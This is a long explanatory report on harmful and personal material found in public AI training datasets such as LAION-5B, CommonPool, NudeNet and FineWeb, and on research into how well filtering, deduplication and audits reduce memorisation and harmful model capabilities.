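Documentation is also thin. In May 2026 the page for the English research-safe edition had no dataset card, the document in which curators normally describe a dataset and its changes. The page also listed 33 models as trained or fine-tuned on this edition. The list is wrong about at least the IDEFICS models, whose files were last updated in October 2023, before the edition existed. The cleaned dataset probably took over the old one's address on Hugging Face and inherited the links to its models.

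Checking the dataset again would be technically easy, because LAION could match its stored fingerprints against the latest lists without opening any links. Publishing the result would be harder. If a new check found 100 more links and LAION removed only those, anyone comparing the new edition with the 2024 one would get a list of links to suspected CSAM. The first 2,236 links were hidden among other removed entries at a ratio of one in 29,000. To hide 100 more equally well, LAION would have to remove about 2.9 million entries. Frequent small updates would each require removing a new batch of mostly harmless entries, while rare large ones would leave newly identified links in circulation for longer.

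## What have checks of other public data found?

### Documents and faces in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues tested how much personal information had got past CommonPool's filters and face blurring, but they did not search for CSAM.

In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded the small edition of CommonPool with its default settings. This edition is a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or one in a thousand, so each item they found represents about a thousand in the full table. They used one program to read text in the pictures and another, Microsoft's Presidio, to flag text that looked like a name, a card number or an identity number. Presidio often flagged random digits as account numbers, so they counted only the documents they had confirmed by eye.

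Hong and colleagues searched by keyword for résumés and cover letters and found 3,770 possible matches, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing illegible pictures, templates and obvious fakes left 805. They then looked for each applicant online and kept a résumé only if a public profile or news page matched it on at least three details, such as a middle name, a job title or a graduation year. This left 168. Multiplying by a thousand gives an estimate of 168,000 for the whole of CommonPool, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 after allowing for sampling error. The headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range.

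Even the top of the range is probably too low, because the search used English keywords and the last step excluded anyone without a public profile. If all 805 plausible résumés were genuine, the total would be about 800,000. Of the 168 confirmed résumés, 112 gave a physical address. Some also listed the applicant's religion, disability, criminal record or children's birth dates.

Hong and colleagues also found passports, driving licences, birth certificates, social security numbers and credit cards with visible security codes, but did not estimate how many. One picture showed a military document with its holder's social security number. The researchers traced it to a social media account in the same name, so the holder had probably posted it. But CommonPool linked to a copy on a different site, which would have remained even if the original post had been deleted.

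To test the blurring, they ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition reported a face where the curators' detector had found none. Hong and colleagues looked at all 1,445 and found human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and nothing relevant in 234. Scaling up the 854 gives:

854 / 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images

With sampling error, the estimate ranges from 100 to 119 million. It excludes faces that both detectors missed, and pictures in which the curators' detector found one face but missed another. However, most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, so many are hard to recognise. The full table also includes links that no longer work, and 21.4% of the links in the small edition failed. Of the 854 images, 48 clearly showed a child under 13, which would mean about 6 million such images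 in all of CommonPool.

Blurring also does not remove information stored inside the image file. Many cameras record where a photograph was taken, and CommonPool's download tool extracts this record by default. About 102,000 pictures in the small edition had a location tag. Hong and colleagues examined 5,000 of these and found that 28.6% had precise coordinates. That works out to about 29,000 pictures in the small edition, or 29 million in the full one. Roughly 6% of the pictures with precise coordinates also included someone's full name.

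### NudeNet and the developer who reported it

NudeNet is a much smaller collection with a much higher concentration of illegal material. It contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and developers use it to train programs that detect nudity. Everyone who downloaded it received the images themselves rather than links to them. The file-sharing site Academic Torrents had offered it since June 2019.

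In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 known or suspected abusive images of minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the Centre could identify or already knew. The Centre used image matching and manual review but did not search for CSAM that was new to it, so the true number may be higher. The total includes some "harmful and abusive" images that may not meet the definition of CSAM.

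That is about one image in a thousand, roughly ten times the rate of suspected CSAM among the LAION-5B entries that Thiel examined. A higher rate is not surprising in a collection of mostly sexual images, because anyone who gathers nude pictures from the web without checking ages is likely to include some of children.

C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, used its images or used a classifier trained on them. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. If those 50 were typical, about 65 of the works used the images and more than twice as many used the classifier. Taking down the images does not affect the classifier.

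C3P investigated because of a tip from Mark Russo, an independent app developer, whose story appears in 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. Russo was building an app that detects explicit images on a user's device and wanted to test it on NudeNet. He unpacked the dataset into his Google Drive. Google's automated system detected CSAM there, and on 31 July 2025 he lost access to his whole account, including 14 years of email and the services that ran his apps and earned money from them.

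Russo appealed the same day and explained that the images came from a research dataset. Google rejected that appeal and a second one. Meanwhile, he reported NudeNet to NCMEC and to C3P, which confirmed the problem and sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents. The site took the dataset down. Russo was still locked out when he contacted 404 Media after its October article on NudeNet. Google restored his account only after 404 Media asked about it, and conceded that it should have recognised the upload as "non-malicious" during its review.

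Google's scanner correctly flagged the images, and its staff knew from the appeal which dataset they came from, but Russo's report to C3P got the dataset removed. By then, hundreds of researchers had cited or used it over six years. 404 Media knows of no other user who reported NudeNet to an organisation that then investigated it. Other developers who hear what happened to Russo may well delete a suspicious dataset without reporting it.

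### Searching text

For text, investigators can search a whole corpus instead of a sample. Altemir Marinas and colleagues built an index of FineWeb-2 that lists, for each word, every document containing it and the positions where it occurs. To find a phrase, the search program compares the lists for its words and keeps the documents where those words appear next to each other.

Researchers searched the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of a filtered FineWeb-2 for slurs and insults listed in a lexicon. They also tried searching for misinformation in part of an English corpus drawn from FineWeb. The top result for the claim that vaccines cause autism was a parenting site's page explaining that the measles vaccine does not cause autism. The search index finds words quickly but does not distinguish pages that repeat a claim from pages that refute it.

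The larger follow-up has the same difficulty. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, a family of open Swiss language models. Nearly all of this text came from FineWeb and its derived datasets. The work took less than 0.1% of the computing needed to train the models, so the computing required is no longer a good reason to leave a large text corpus unsearched.

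About 1.25 billion English documents contained at least one term from the lexicon. Judging by the reported indexing speed, that is nearly a quarter of all the English documents. But the lexicon includes words such as "dying" and "killing", which news reports need to use. In French, three vulgar words produced 189.6 million hits. One of them is *péter*, and because the index ignores capitals and accents, the count presumably includes every mention of someone called Peter.

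Altemir Mariñas and colleagues say that many of the most frequent terms are harmless in context. More usefully, they found that rare terms with little use outside chemical weapons appeared in substantial numbers in languages other than English. A curator who filters only English text would miss these.

### Measuring harm in context

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) sampled a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Distinguishing harmful pages from pages about harm requires reading them, so the team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort them into safe, "topical" and "toxic". A news report about terrorism, for example, is topical, while a page that endorses terrorism is toxic.

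| Source | Toxic | Toxic: sexual | Toxic: self-harm | Topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 10.6% |

FineWeb's share of toxic sexual pages was less than half of Common Crawl's, but its overall share of toxic pages was almost the same. Pages that encourage self-harm, mainly through extreme dieting or suicidal thinking, made up a larger share of FineWeb than of Common Crawl. One likely reason is that FineWeb's quality filters remove many shopping pages, which raises the share of everything that remains.

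These percentages depend on how often the model was wrong. Mendu and colleagues tested it on 491 pages that experts had labelled. It found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. However, about a third of the test pages were toxic, far more than on the ordinary web. These results imply that the model wrongly flagged about 20 of the roughly 320 non-toxic pages, or 6%.

If the model made that mistake on 6% of ordinary pages, false alarms alone would exceed the 4.1% it flagged in Common Crawl. Its error rate must therefore be lower on ordinary pages, most of which are easier to judge than the test pages, but the test does not show how much lower. The table is good evidence that a few percent of pages are a problem, but weaker evidence that FineWeb is worse than C4, because FineWeb also has more of the topical pages that the model is most likely to misjudge. The study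 covers only English.

Chinese corpora vary much more. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) took a small sample of the Chinese text in each of 11 open corpora and ran an algorithm that repeatedly joins characters that often appear together. A phrase that spam sites repeat thousands of times ends up as a single token, so the method can find new slang that no keyword list contains. A language model then sorted the tokens into categories using web search results.

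The share of "polluted" tokens ranged from 0.5% in WuDao, a curated Chinese corpus, to 83% in OSCAR, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl. Most of the polluted tokens in OSCAR were pornographic. In mC4, the multilingual version of C4, 25% of tokens were polluted, nearly all of them related to gambling. In a test, auditing a 0.25% sample was 148 times faster than auditing the full text and gave category shares within about 4% of the full-text results.

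Zhang and colleagues' 83% figure for OSCAR counts only tokens with at least three Chinese characters. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two, so the measure leaves out much ordinary writing. Their categories also include online games and video, which are mostly harmless. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 83% of OSCAR's Chinese text is pornography or spam. The differences between corpora are more reliable than the percentages themselves, and they suggest that careful selection works. The five cleanest corpora, each under 1%, all used quality filters, trusted sources or collection methods designed for Chinese.

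Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to six Common Crawl snapshots, one per year from 2021 to 2026. The polluted share was 35% in 2021, 63% in 2023, 35% again in 2024 and 80% in 2026. Gambling terms almost disappeared over this period while pornographic ones multiplied. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens in the 11 open corpora, 96% appeared in only one corpus. A blocklist made for one corpus in one year would therefore miss most of the polluted terms in another.

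Checks for a narrower target can give firmer answers. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb-2, found several clusters of pornographic spam and measured how well the corpus's automatic masking of personal data had worked. Markers left by the masking appeared in 3.74% of sampled documents, while an unmasked email address remained in only 0.009%. The masking missed few email addresses, but FineWeb-2 has about 5 billion documents, so at the Slovak rate some 450,000 would still contain one. The masking covers only email and IP addresses, and *EngGPT2* warns that names and phone numbers may remain.

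An even narrower search looked for pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a scan of 443 million FineWeb documents from two Common Crawl snapshots. The snapshots were known to contain 36 Nepenthes pages, and one had reached FineWeb. A similar share, 3%, survived a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, which suggests that the filters remove most such pages but can't be relied on to remove them all.

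### Amazon's 380,000 reports

The largest known check took place inside a company. In the United States, online services report CSAM to NCMEC on a form with a checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how a rise in these reports was interpreted. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. The headline was that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, and journalists and a US Senate press release repeated that interpretation for months.

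On 29 January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported that Amazon had found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) while scanning data gathered to train its models. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* contains the full investigation. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images. All of them came from comparing files with hashes of known CSAM showing real victims. Amazon removed the files before training.

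The figure of 380,000 also includes false positives, so it is not a count of illegal images. Amazon had deliberately set a loose matching threshold so as not to miss anything. It acknowledged that this produced "a high percentage of false positives" but did not give the percentage. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only a week earlier.

NCMEC could do almost nothing with the reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs its reporting line, said that Amazon gave little or no information about where the files came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online. Amazon replied that it didn't have these details because of how it had obtained the data from outside sources. NCMEC also told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes. Amazon's explanation may account for the missing addresses, but it doesn't account for the missing hashes,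 because Amazon must have computed a hash for each file to find the match.

Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon, which could have explained its reports in a few sentences at the start, and NCMEC, which had known since at least February 2025 that companies ticked the box for very different reasons. She is right about the confusion, but she goes too far in concluding that there was never a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. Excluding Amazon's, there were still 105,000 reports in the first half of 2025, more than all companies sent in the whole of 2024. AI-related reports of some kind had clearly become more common, though the checkbox doesn't show whether they involved generated images, users' requests or something else.

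Other companies also scan their training data. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found potential CSAM and reported it. Meta said it searches for such material but would not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. McNulty said that companies other than Amazon sent very few reports, but that these had enough detail for the police to use. The number may be low because these companies have cleaner data, stricter matching limits or less thorough scans. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies don't publish how much they scanned or how.

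### Was any public source repaired?

NudeNet is the only one of these datasets known to have changed after a check. It was withdrawn, and no cleaned edition appears to have replaced it. C3P says the images it identified are no longer available from Academic Torrents.

CommonPool would be harder to correct. Hong and colleagues worked from a sample, so they could estimate how many résumés the dataset contains but couldn't locate most of them. If the curators deleted all 168 confirmed résumés, about 99.9% of the estimated total would remain. To find the rest, someone would have to repeat the search on the full table and check more than three million candidates by hand. The curators don't appear to have released a corrected edition.

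A complete text index doesn't have this limitation, because it can list every matching document. But so far, users have cleaned only their own copies. Apertus's developers masked bank account numbers, filtered toxic text in nine languages and removed websites that had opted out of AI crawling, but they did this in their own training data, not in the FineWeb datasets that other people download. Amazon also cleaned its own data and didn't say where the data came from. If some of the files came from a public dataset, that dataset's other users have had no warning.

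Child-protection organisations could check CommonPool for CSAM much as LAION checked its own dataset. The two datasets overlap, so some links that LAION removed may still be in CommonPool, unless its curators' filter for explicit images caught them. An organisation with a list of SHA-256 hashes could compare it with the hashes the curators published, without opening any links. Nobody appears to have published the results of such a check for CommonPool, COYO-700M or LAION's newer video index.

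## How much does harmful training data affect a model?

Harmful material in a web corpus can do damage in three ways. Copying and keeping an image of abuse harms the person shown, even if nobody trains a model on the image. A model can memorise an item and later reproduce it. Training data can also give a model a capability, such as making new abuse images or answering questions about dangerous viruses. Cleaning a corpus prevents some of these harms much better than others.

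### Possession

According to a passage of Thiel's report that Hendrix quoted, anyone who had downloaded the pictures listed in LAION-5B, even in late 2023, possessed thousands of illegal images. This harm depends on the number of copies, not their share of the dataset. An abuse image records the same crime whether it is among ten pictures or six billion, and each download creates another copy that the victim cannot get back. The victims whom C3P recognised in NudeNet have reason to want the images deleted, regardless of what a classifier learned from them.

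A curator can keep such an image off users' disks entirely only by removing every copy before release.

### Memorisation

A model has memorised an item if someone can get a nearly exact copy of it back out. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for such copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model trained on 160 million images. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 images with the most duplicates. Pictures generated from the same caption normally differ because each starts from random noise, so the team treated ten or more nearly identical pictures as a sign of memorisation and checked them against the training images.

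It found 109 near-copies, about one for every 3,200 captions, and 58% of them were photographs of a recognisable person. Most of the originals had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. A hundred copies make up less than one in a million of the training images, so a picture can be a tiny part of a dataset and still appear often enough for a model to memorise it.

This search covered only heavily duplicated images, so the team also tried the images least like the rest of the data. They recovered none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion and 3 of 500 from Google's Imagen, and each of the three had appeared only once in the training data. Nasr and colleagues think Imagen memorised more because it was larger and its developers trained it for longer on fewer images.

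In the segment of LAION-5B for which Thiel's duplicate counts are known, matched abuse images appeared up to eight times each. This is far below 100, so Stable Diffusion probably did not memorise most of them. However, the Imagen result shows that some models can memorise an image even if it appears only once.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation in text. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by torrent. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of each correct token, given all the tokens before it:

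p = Pr(z₅₁ | z₁…z₅₀) × Pr(z₅₂ | z₁…z₅₁) × … × Pr(z₁₀₀ | z₁…z₉₉)

The product shrinks quickly. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, p would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given just the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced nearly the whole book. It probably memorised these books because people quote and copy popular books all over the web. If so, a model is less likely to memorise a résumé that appears once in a corpus than one that dozens of job sites have copied.

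Removing duplicates is therefore an easy defence against memorisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that Beam's developers removed duplicate and near-duplicate sequences before training for this reason. They also filtered out sexual content and tried to remove sensitive personal information.

Many developers can't use this defence, though, because they start from a model someone else has trained. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) gives this as a reason to suppress memorised images when the model generates pictures. Suppression can stop the model from producing a copy, but it does not remove the image from the model.

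### Combining separate concepts

The 1,008 validated images were a tiny part of LAION-5B, and a model might be able to produce abuse images without having been trained on any. US law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that this definition joins two concepts, and that image generators can combine concepts that appear only separately in their training data. For example, a generator can draw a giraffe in a spacesuit even though no photograph of one exists. In the same way, training on legal pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be enough for a model to produce abuse images.

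Thiel largely agrees. He told Hendrix that the first versions of Stable Diffusion could produce CSAM because their developers had trained them on both adult sexual material and images of children. In his Stanford report, he argued that the abuse images themselves probably still had some influence. He was particularly concerned about repeated copies, which reinforce the likeness of specific victims.

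In 2023, Thiel knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real schoolchildren. Generated images can also distress survivors of earlier abuse and waste the time of investigators looking for real victims.

One experiment helps show how much the amount of training data matters. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator several times, changing only the mix and number of training images. A classifier labelled images as unsafe if they fell into any of nine categories, including nudity, violence and self-harm. The team then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to produce unsafe images.

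| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 25.5% |
| About 8 million | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Unsafe training images made the models less safe, but their share of the training data mattered more than their number. Models trained on 96,000 unsafe images mixed into 8 million produced unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time when someone tried to get them. The rate rose to 26.2% when the same 96,000 were mixed into 1 million. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe whatever the training data.

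If the effect of harmful data depends on its share of the dataset, the abuse images in LAION-5B probably added little to what generators can do. All 3,226 suspected instances together make up 0.00006% of the dataset. The smallest nonzero share that Friedrich and colleagues tested was 0.6%, about 11,000 times higher. But LAION's detector flagged 3% of the images as unsafe, well within the range where the experiment found an effect. Thiel's concern about explicit content in general therefore has good support.

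His concern about repeated copies is better supported for memorisation than for capability. Friedrich and colleagues trained one model for twice as long on data with 0.6% unsafe images, which doubled its exposure to each unsafe image. Its unsafe rate barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%. However, the team could not lawfully test illegal images, and a rare type of image might have a different effect from these broad categories.

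The experiment also supports the argument about combining concepts. A model trained on no flagged images still gave unsafe results 16.6% of the time. The team suspected that its classifier had missed some unsafe images, so it removed every image that at least one of four classifiers had flagged and retrained the model, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. The rate was 23.1% when the team used real photographs from the web instead of the synthetic images used in the other runs, even though the classifier had passed every photograph. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model was probably combining harmless parts into unsafe pictures.

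### Removing images of children

If a model can combine two concepts, a developer could try removing one of them from its training data. The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies have pledged to follow recommendations from the two groups.

Creţu and colleagues tested whether this works. They first compared more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in captioned images. The best one found 93.9% of the images of children in a labelled sample, but it also flagged 35% of the images without children. They then used it to filter two datasets, which removed more than a quarter of each.

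| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of images removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Images of children left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |

More images of children remained in LAION-Face partly because the filter found only 87.3% of the images of children in that dataset. A slightly better method existed for LAION-Face, but running it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days.

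The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. They could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, so they tested for a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Human raters judged whether each generated image showed such a child.

Filtering made such pictures only slightly harder to get. With the filtered models, a user needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to ten more than with an unfiltered model, according to Koltermann (2026) in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. Needing 12 attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 22% per attempt (1 − 0.78¹² ≈ 0.95). Creţu told Koltermann that filtering is "not hard enough to stop a determined user".

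The researchers found that filtering gives no protection for open-weight models, because users can modify the model and undo nearly all of the filter's effect. Even a perfect filter would not prevent this. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not draw a Pokémon character that first appeared after its training, just as if a filter had removed every picture of it. After the researchers modified the model, it could draw the character.

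Filtering also had side effects. The children in the pictures looked about seven years older on average. Models trained on the filtered LAION-Face data were worse at drawing playgrounds, and women generated from the prompt "mother" looked older. A more drastic filter does stop prompts from producing the removed content. An earlier team removed all images of people from its training data and then could not get its model to draw people, but few users would want a model with that limitation.

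Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be even weaker for commercial models, because more images of children remain after filtering a larger dataset. Their own results don't settle this. The LAION-Face model needed fewer attempts than the CC3M one, but its filtered data had both more images of children and a higher share of them (about 2.1% against 0.6%). Friedrich and colleagues found that the share matters more than the number, at least between 1 million and 8 million images. If that holds for billions of images, a better detector could still help a great deal against prompting.

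Another limitation is the use of children wearing glasses as a substitute for illegal images. Glasses appear in many ordinary photographs of children, so a model may combine these two concepts more easily than other pairs. The study is good evidence that imperfect filtering leaves a model able to depict children, but weaker evidence of how many attempts it would take to produce illegal images.

Removing explicit images, the other option, has some advantages. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, filtering reduced sexual content and nudity the most but hardly reduced hate and self-harm. It had no measurable effect on image quality. Removing explicit images should also do less damage to related concepts such as playgrounds.

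But this option isn't reliable either. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images with high unsafe scores, but researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit pictures. Later training can also undo some of the benefit. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model further on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

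### Removing knowledge from text

Filtering has worked better against specialised knowledge in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from a version of the DCLM web corpus. The strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version, used in the last stage, ran suspicious documents through a classifier and kept those it labelled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

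The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on one test of hazardous biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Even after another 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, they knew less about the subject than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training typically fail within a few hundred steps.

This protection doesn't stop the models from using hazardous information they are given, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very many and that someone able to run 100 steps of training could probably run many more. They think getting suitable text would be harder, since the collection they used was part of a project that cost over $200,000.

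Dropping whole documents also wastes harmless text. An article about growing vegetables without soil, for example, may mention salmonella in one sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest.

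They measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one on medical text. For their largest models, this was about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computing with word-level filtering, and about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The largest model with word-level filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams, with only a slight loss in biology and none in more distant subjects.

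### When toxic text helps

Toxic language is a different case. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained a series of models with 1 billion parameters on C4 and text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 text the same and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from one of their two tests.

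| Correction after training | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal numerical values away from a pattern associated with toxicity as it generates text. The model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic before steering but much easier to steer. Li and colleagues think this is because it had learned to represent toxicity more separately from other concepts, so steering could reduce toxicity with less damage to the rest of the model. With steering, results were best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan and worsened above that.

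These results are a poor argument for leaving a web corpus uncleaned. The improvement was small with two of the four corrections, and a developer who applied no correction would end up with a more toxic model. The comparison model was also trained on some toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues classified about 2% of C4's pages as toxic. The results support labelling toxic text instead of deleting it, so that developers can choose how much to include. LAION took this approach with explicit images. It makes sense for legal material, but a curator cannot keep illegal images for this reason.

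O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. Specialised knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove most of it. A model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness without precise knowledge, from text all over the web. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

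Rathi and Radford give a related explanation for why filtering need not make a model harder to control. They trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model trained on data with medical words removed refused about twice as often as the one trained on unfiltered data, because it only had to recognise unfamiliar words. To recognise an insult, however, a model has to distinguish harmful from harmless uses of familiar words.

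Most developers don't yet filter this carefully. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most use simple rules, such as blocking certain web addresses or swear words, which remove only a small amount of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues found that the leading companies that mentioned filtering didn't say precisely what they had removed or how well the filtering had worked.

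### Which harms cleaning reduces

Cleaning works best when the harm comes from the item itself. Deleting an illegal image prevents new copies, and removing duplicates makes a model less likely to reproduce someone's photograph or address. Cleaning can also keep a model from learning a specialised subject if nearly all of the relevant text is in a small part of the corpus that a filter can find.

Deleting harmful data does little to prevent abilities that a model can build from common material. Children and nudity are both common in web images, so a generator can still learn nearly everything it would need to produce CSAM after the known CSAM is deleted. LAION's removal of 2,236 links was worth doing because it prevented copies, but it probably made almost no difference to what a model trained on the dataset can produce. The research-safe edition, which leaves out most explicit images, has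 a better chance of making new models safer. It doesn't change the models that developers have already trained, which is where Thiel thought most of the harm was.

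## Does every user of a corpus get the same data?

Users of a link index can get different pictures, because they download them from the web at different times. Suppose one laboratory downloads the pictures listed in LAION-5B in 2022, including one of a runner at a finish line. By 2024 the runner's club has replaced it with a picture of another member at the same address, so a second laboratory gets the wrong runner with the old caption. By 2026 the site has closed, and a third laboratory gets no picture from that address. All three would report that they had trained on LAION-5B.

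### How fast the links decay

CommonPool is useful for measuring how quickly links fail because its curators kept only images they could download, so every link worked in March 2023. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links that Hong and colleagues tried had failed. If the rate of loss is constant, about 11% of links fail each year, and half would stop working within six years.

Some downloads fail even though the picture is still online. Dead or broken links caused 35.4% of the errors, and websites refusing permission caused another 19%. Some of the refused pictures opened when the researchers tried them by hand, so the sites had probably recognised and blocked the download script. A site may block one user's script but not another's, so even two downloads on the same day can differ.

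Other teams have had similar losses. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, could get 98.3 million (77%) of the 128 million images in CommonPool's medium edition. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports fetching 76.1% of 372 million DataComp links. Only 39.6% of the links gave a usable image, mainly because the team rejected small pictures.

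Other web datasets have the same problem as CommonPool. Lakic, Rossetto and Bernstein (2023), in *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets*, examined 24 datasets containing more than 270 million links in total and found that over 20% of the content was no longer available.

A working link may also lead to a different picture. Carlini and colleagues compared the 408 million images in LAION-400M at its 2021 release with two later downloads. By their strict measure, 175 million had changed by April 2022 and 183 million by August. If websites had been replacing pictures at a steady rate, those four months would have added far more than 8 million. Much of the measured change probably comes from resizing and other processing, and the number of pictures actually replaced must be much smaller.

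Text has the same problem when a curator publishes only links. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) released an index of 122 million web pages and PDF documents from German academic websites. They withheld the text because European law leaves it unclear whether a curator may redistribute it. On 3 August 2026 they tried to download a sample of 10,000 records of each kind, and estimated that 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs could still be downloaded. They could get 75% of the web pages from the June 2025 crawl but only 19% of those from February 2013. Their tool obeys each site's current rules for crawlers, so some of the missing pages are still online.

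Far fewer records, 5% of the web pages and 8% of the PDFs, gave exactly the original text. With PDFs, the software rather than the website often caused the differences. More than half of the downloaded PDFs were identical to the archived files, but only 36% of these produced the same text, because the program that reads the pages does not always give the same output.

### What this does to audits and experiments

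An auditor who downloads a link index today can miss material that earlier users still have. In CommonPool, links whose captions mentioned credit cards, social security numbers or invoices failed slightly more often than average. Someone who downloaded the same entries in 2023 probably has a few more of these documents than Hong and colleagues could find.

Auditing a model is harder still. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) examines tests of whether a particular image was in a model's training data. To evaluate such a test, researchers need images they know were used in training. In this study, about 10% of the LAION links tried were dead, and the researchers could not be certain that the live links still led to the images used to train Stable Diffusion.

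Link decay also makes research results harder to compare. In the DataComp project, research groups compete to select the best training images from a common pool. The medium pool nominally has 128 million images, but *Filter Like You Test* (2025) reports that different groups worked with 110, 116, 119 or 128 million. When an experiment with a selection method called DFN was repeated for that paper on a 119-million-image copy, the average test score was 36.4%, compared with the published 37.3%. A rival method, HYPE+DFN, had a published score of 37.9%. The gap between DFN's two scores (0.9 points) was therefore larger than the gap between the two methods' published scores (0.6 points). Chance variation between training runs may explain part of DFN's lower score, but a ranking based on such small margins isn't reliable unless everyone uses the same images.

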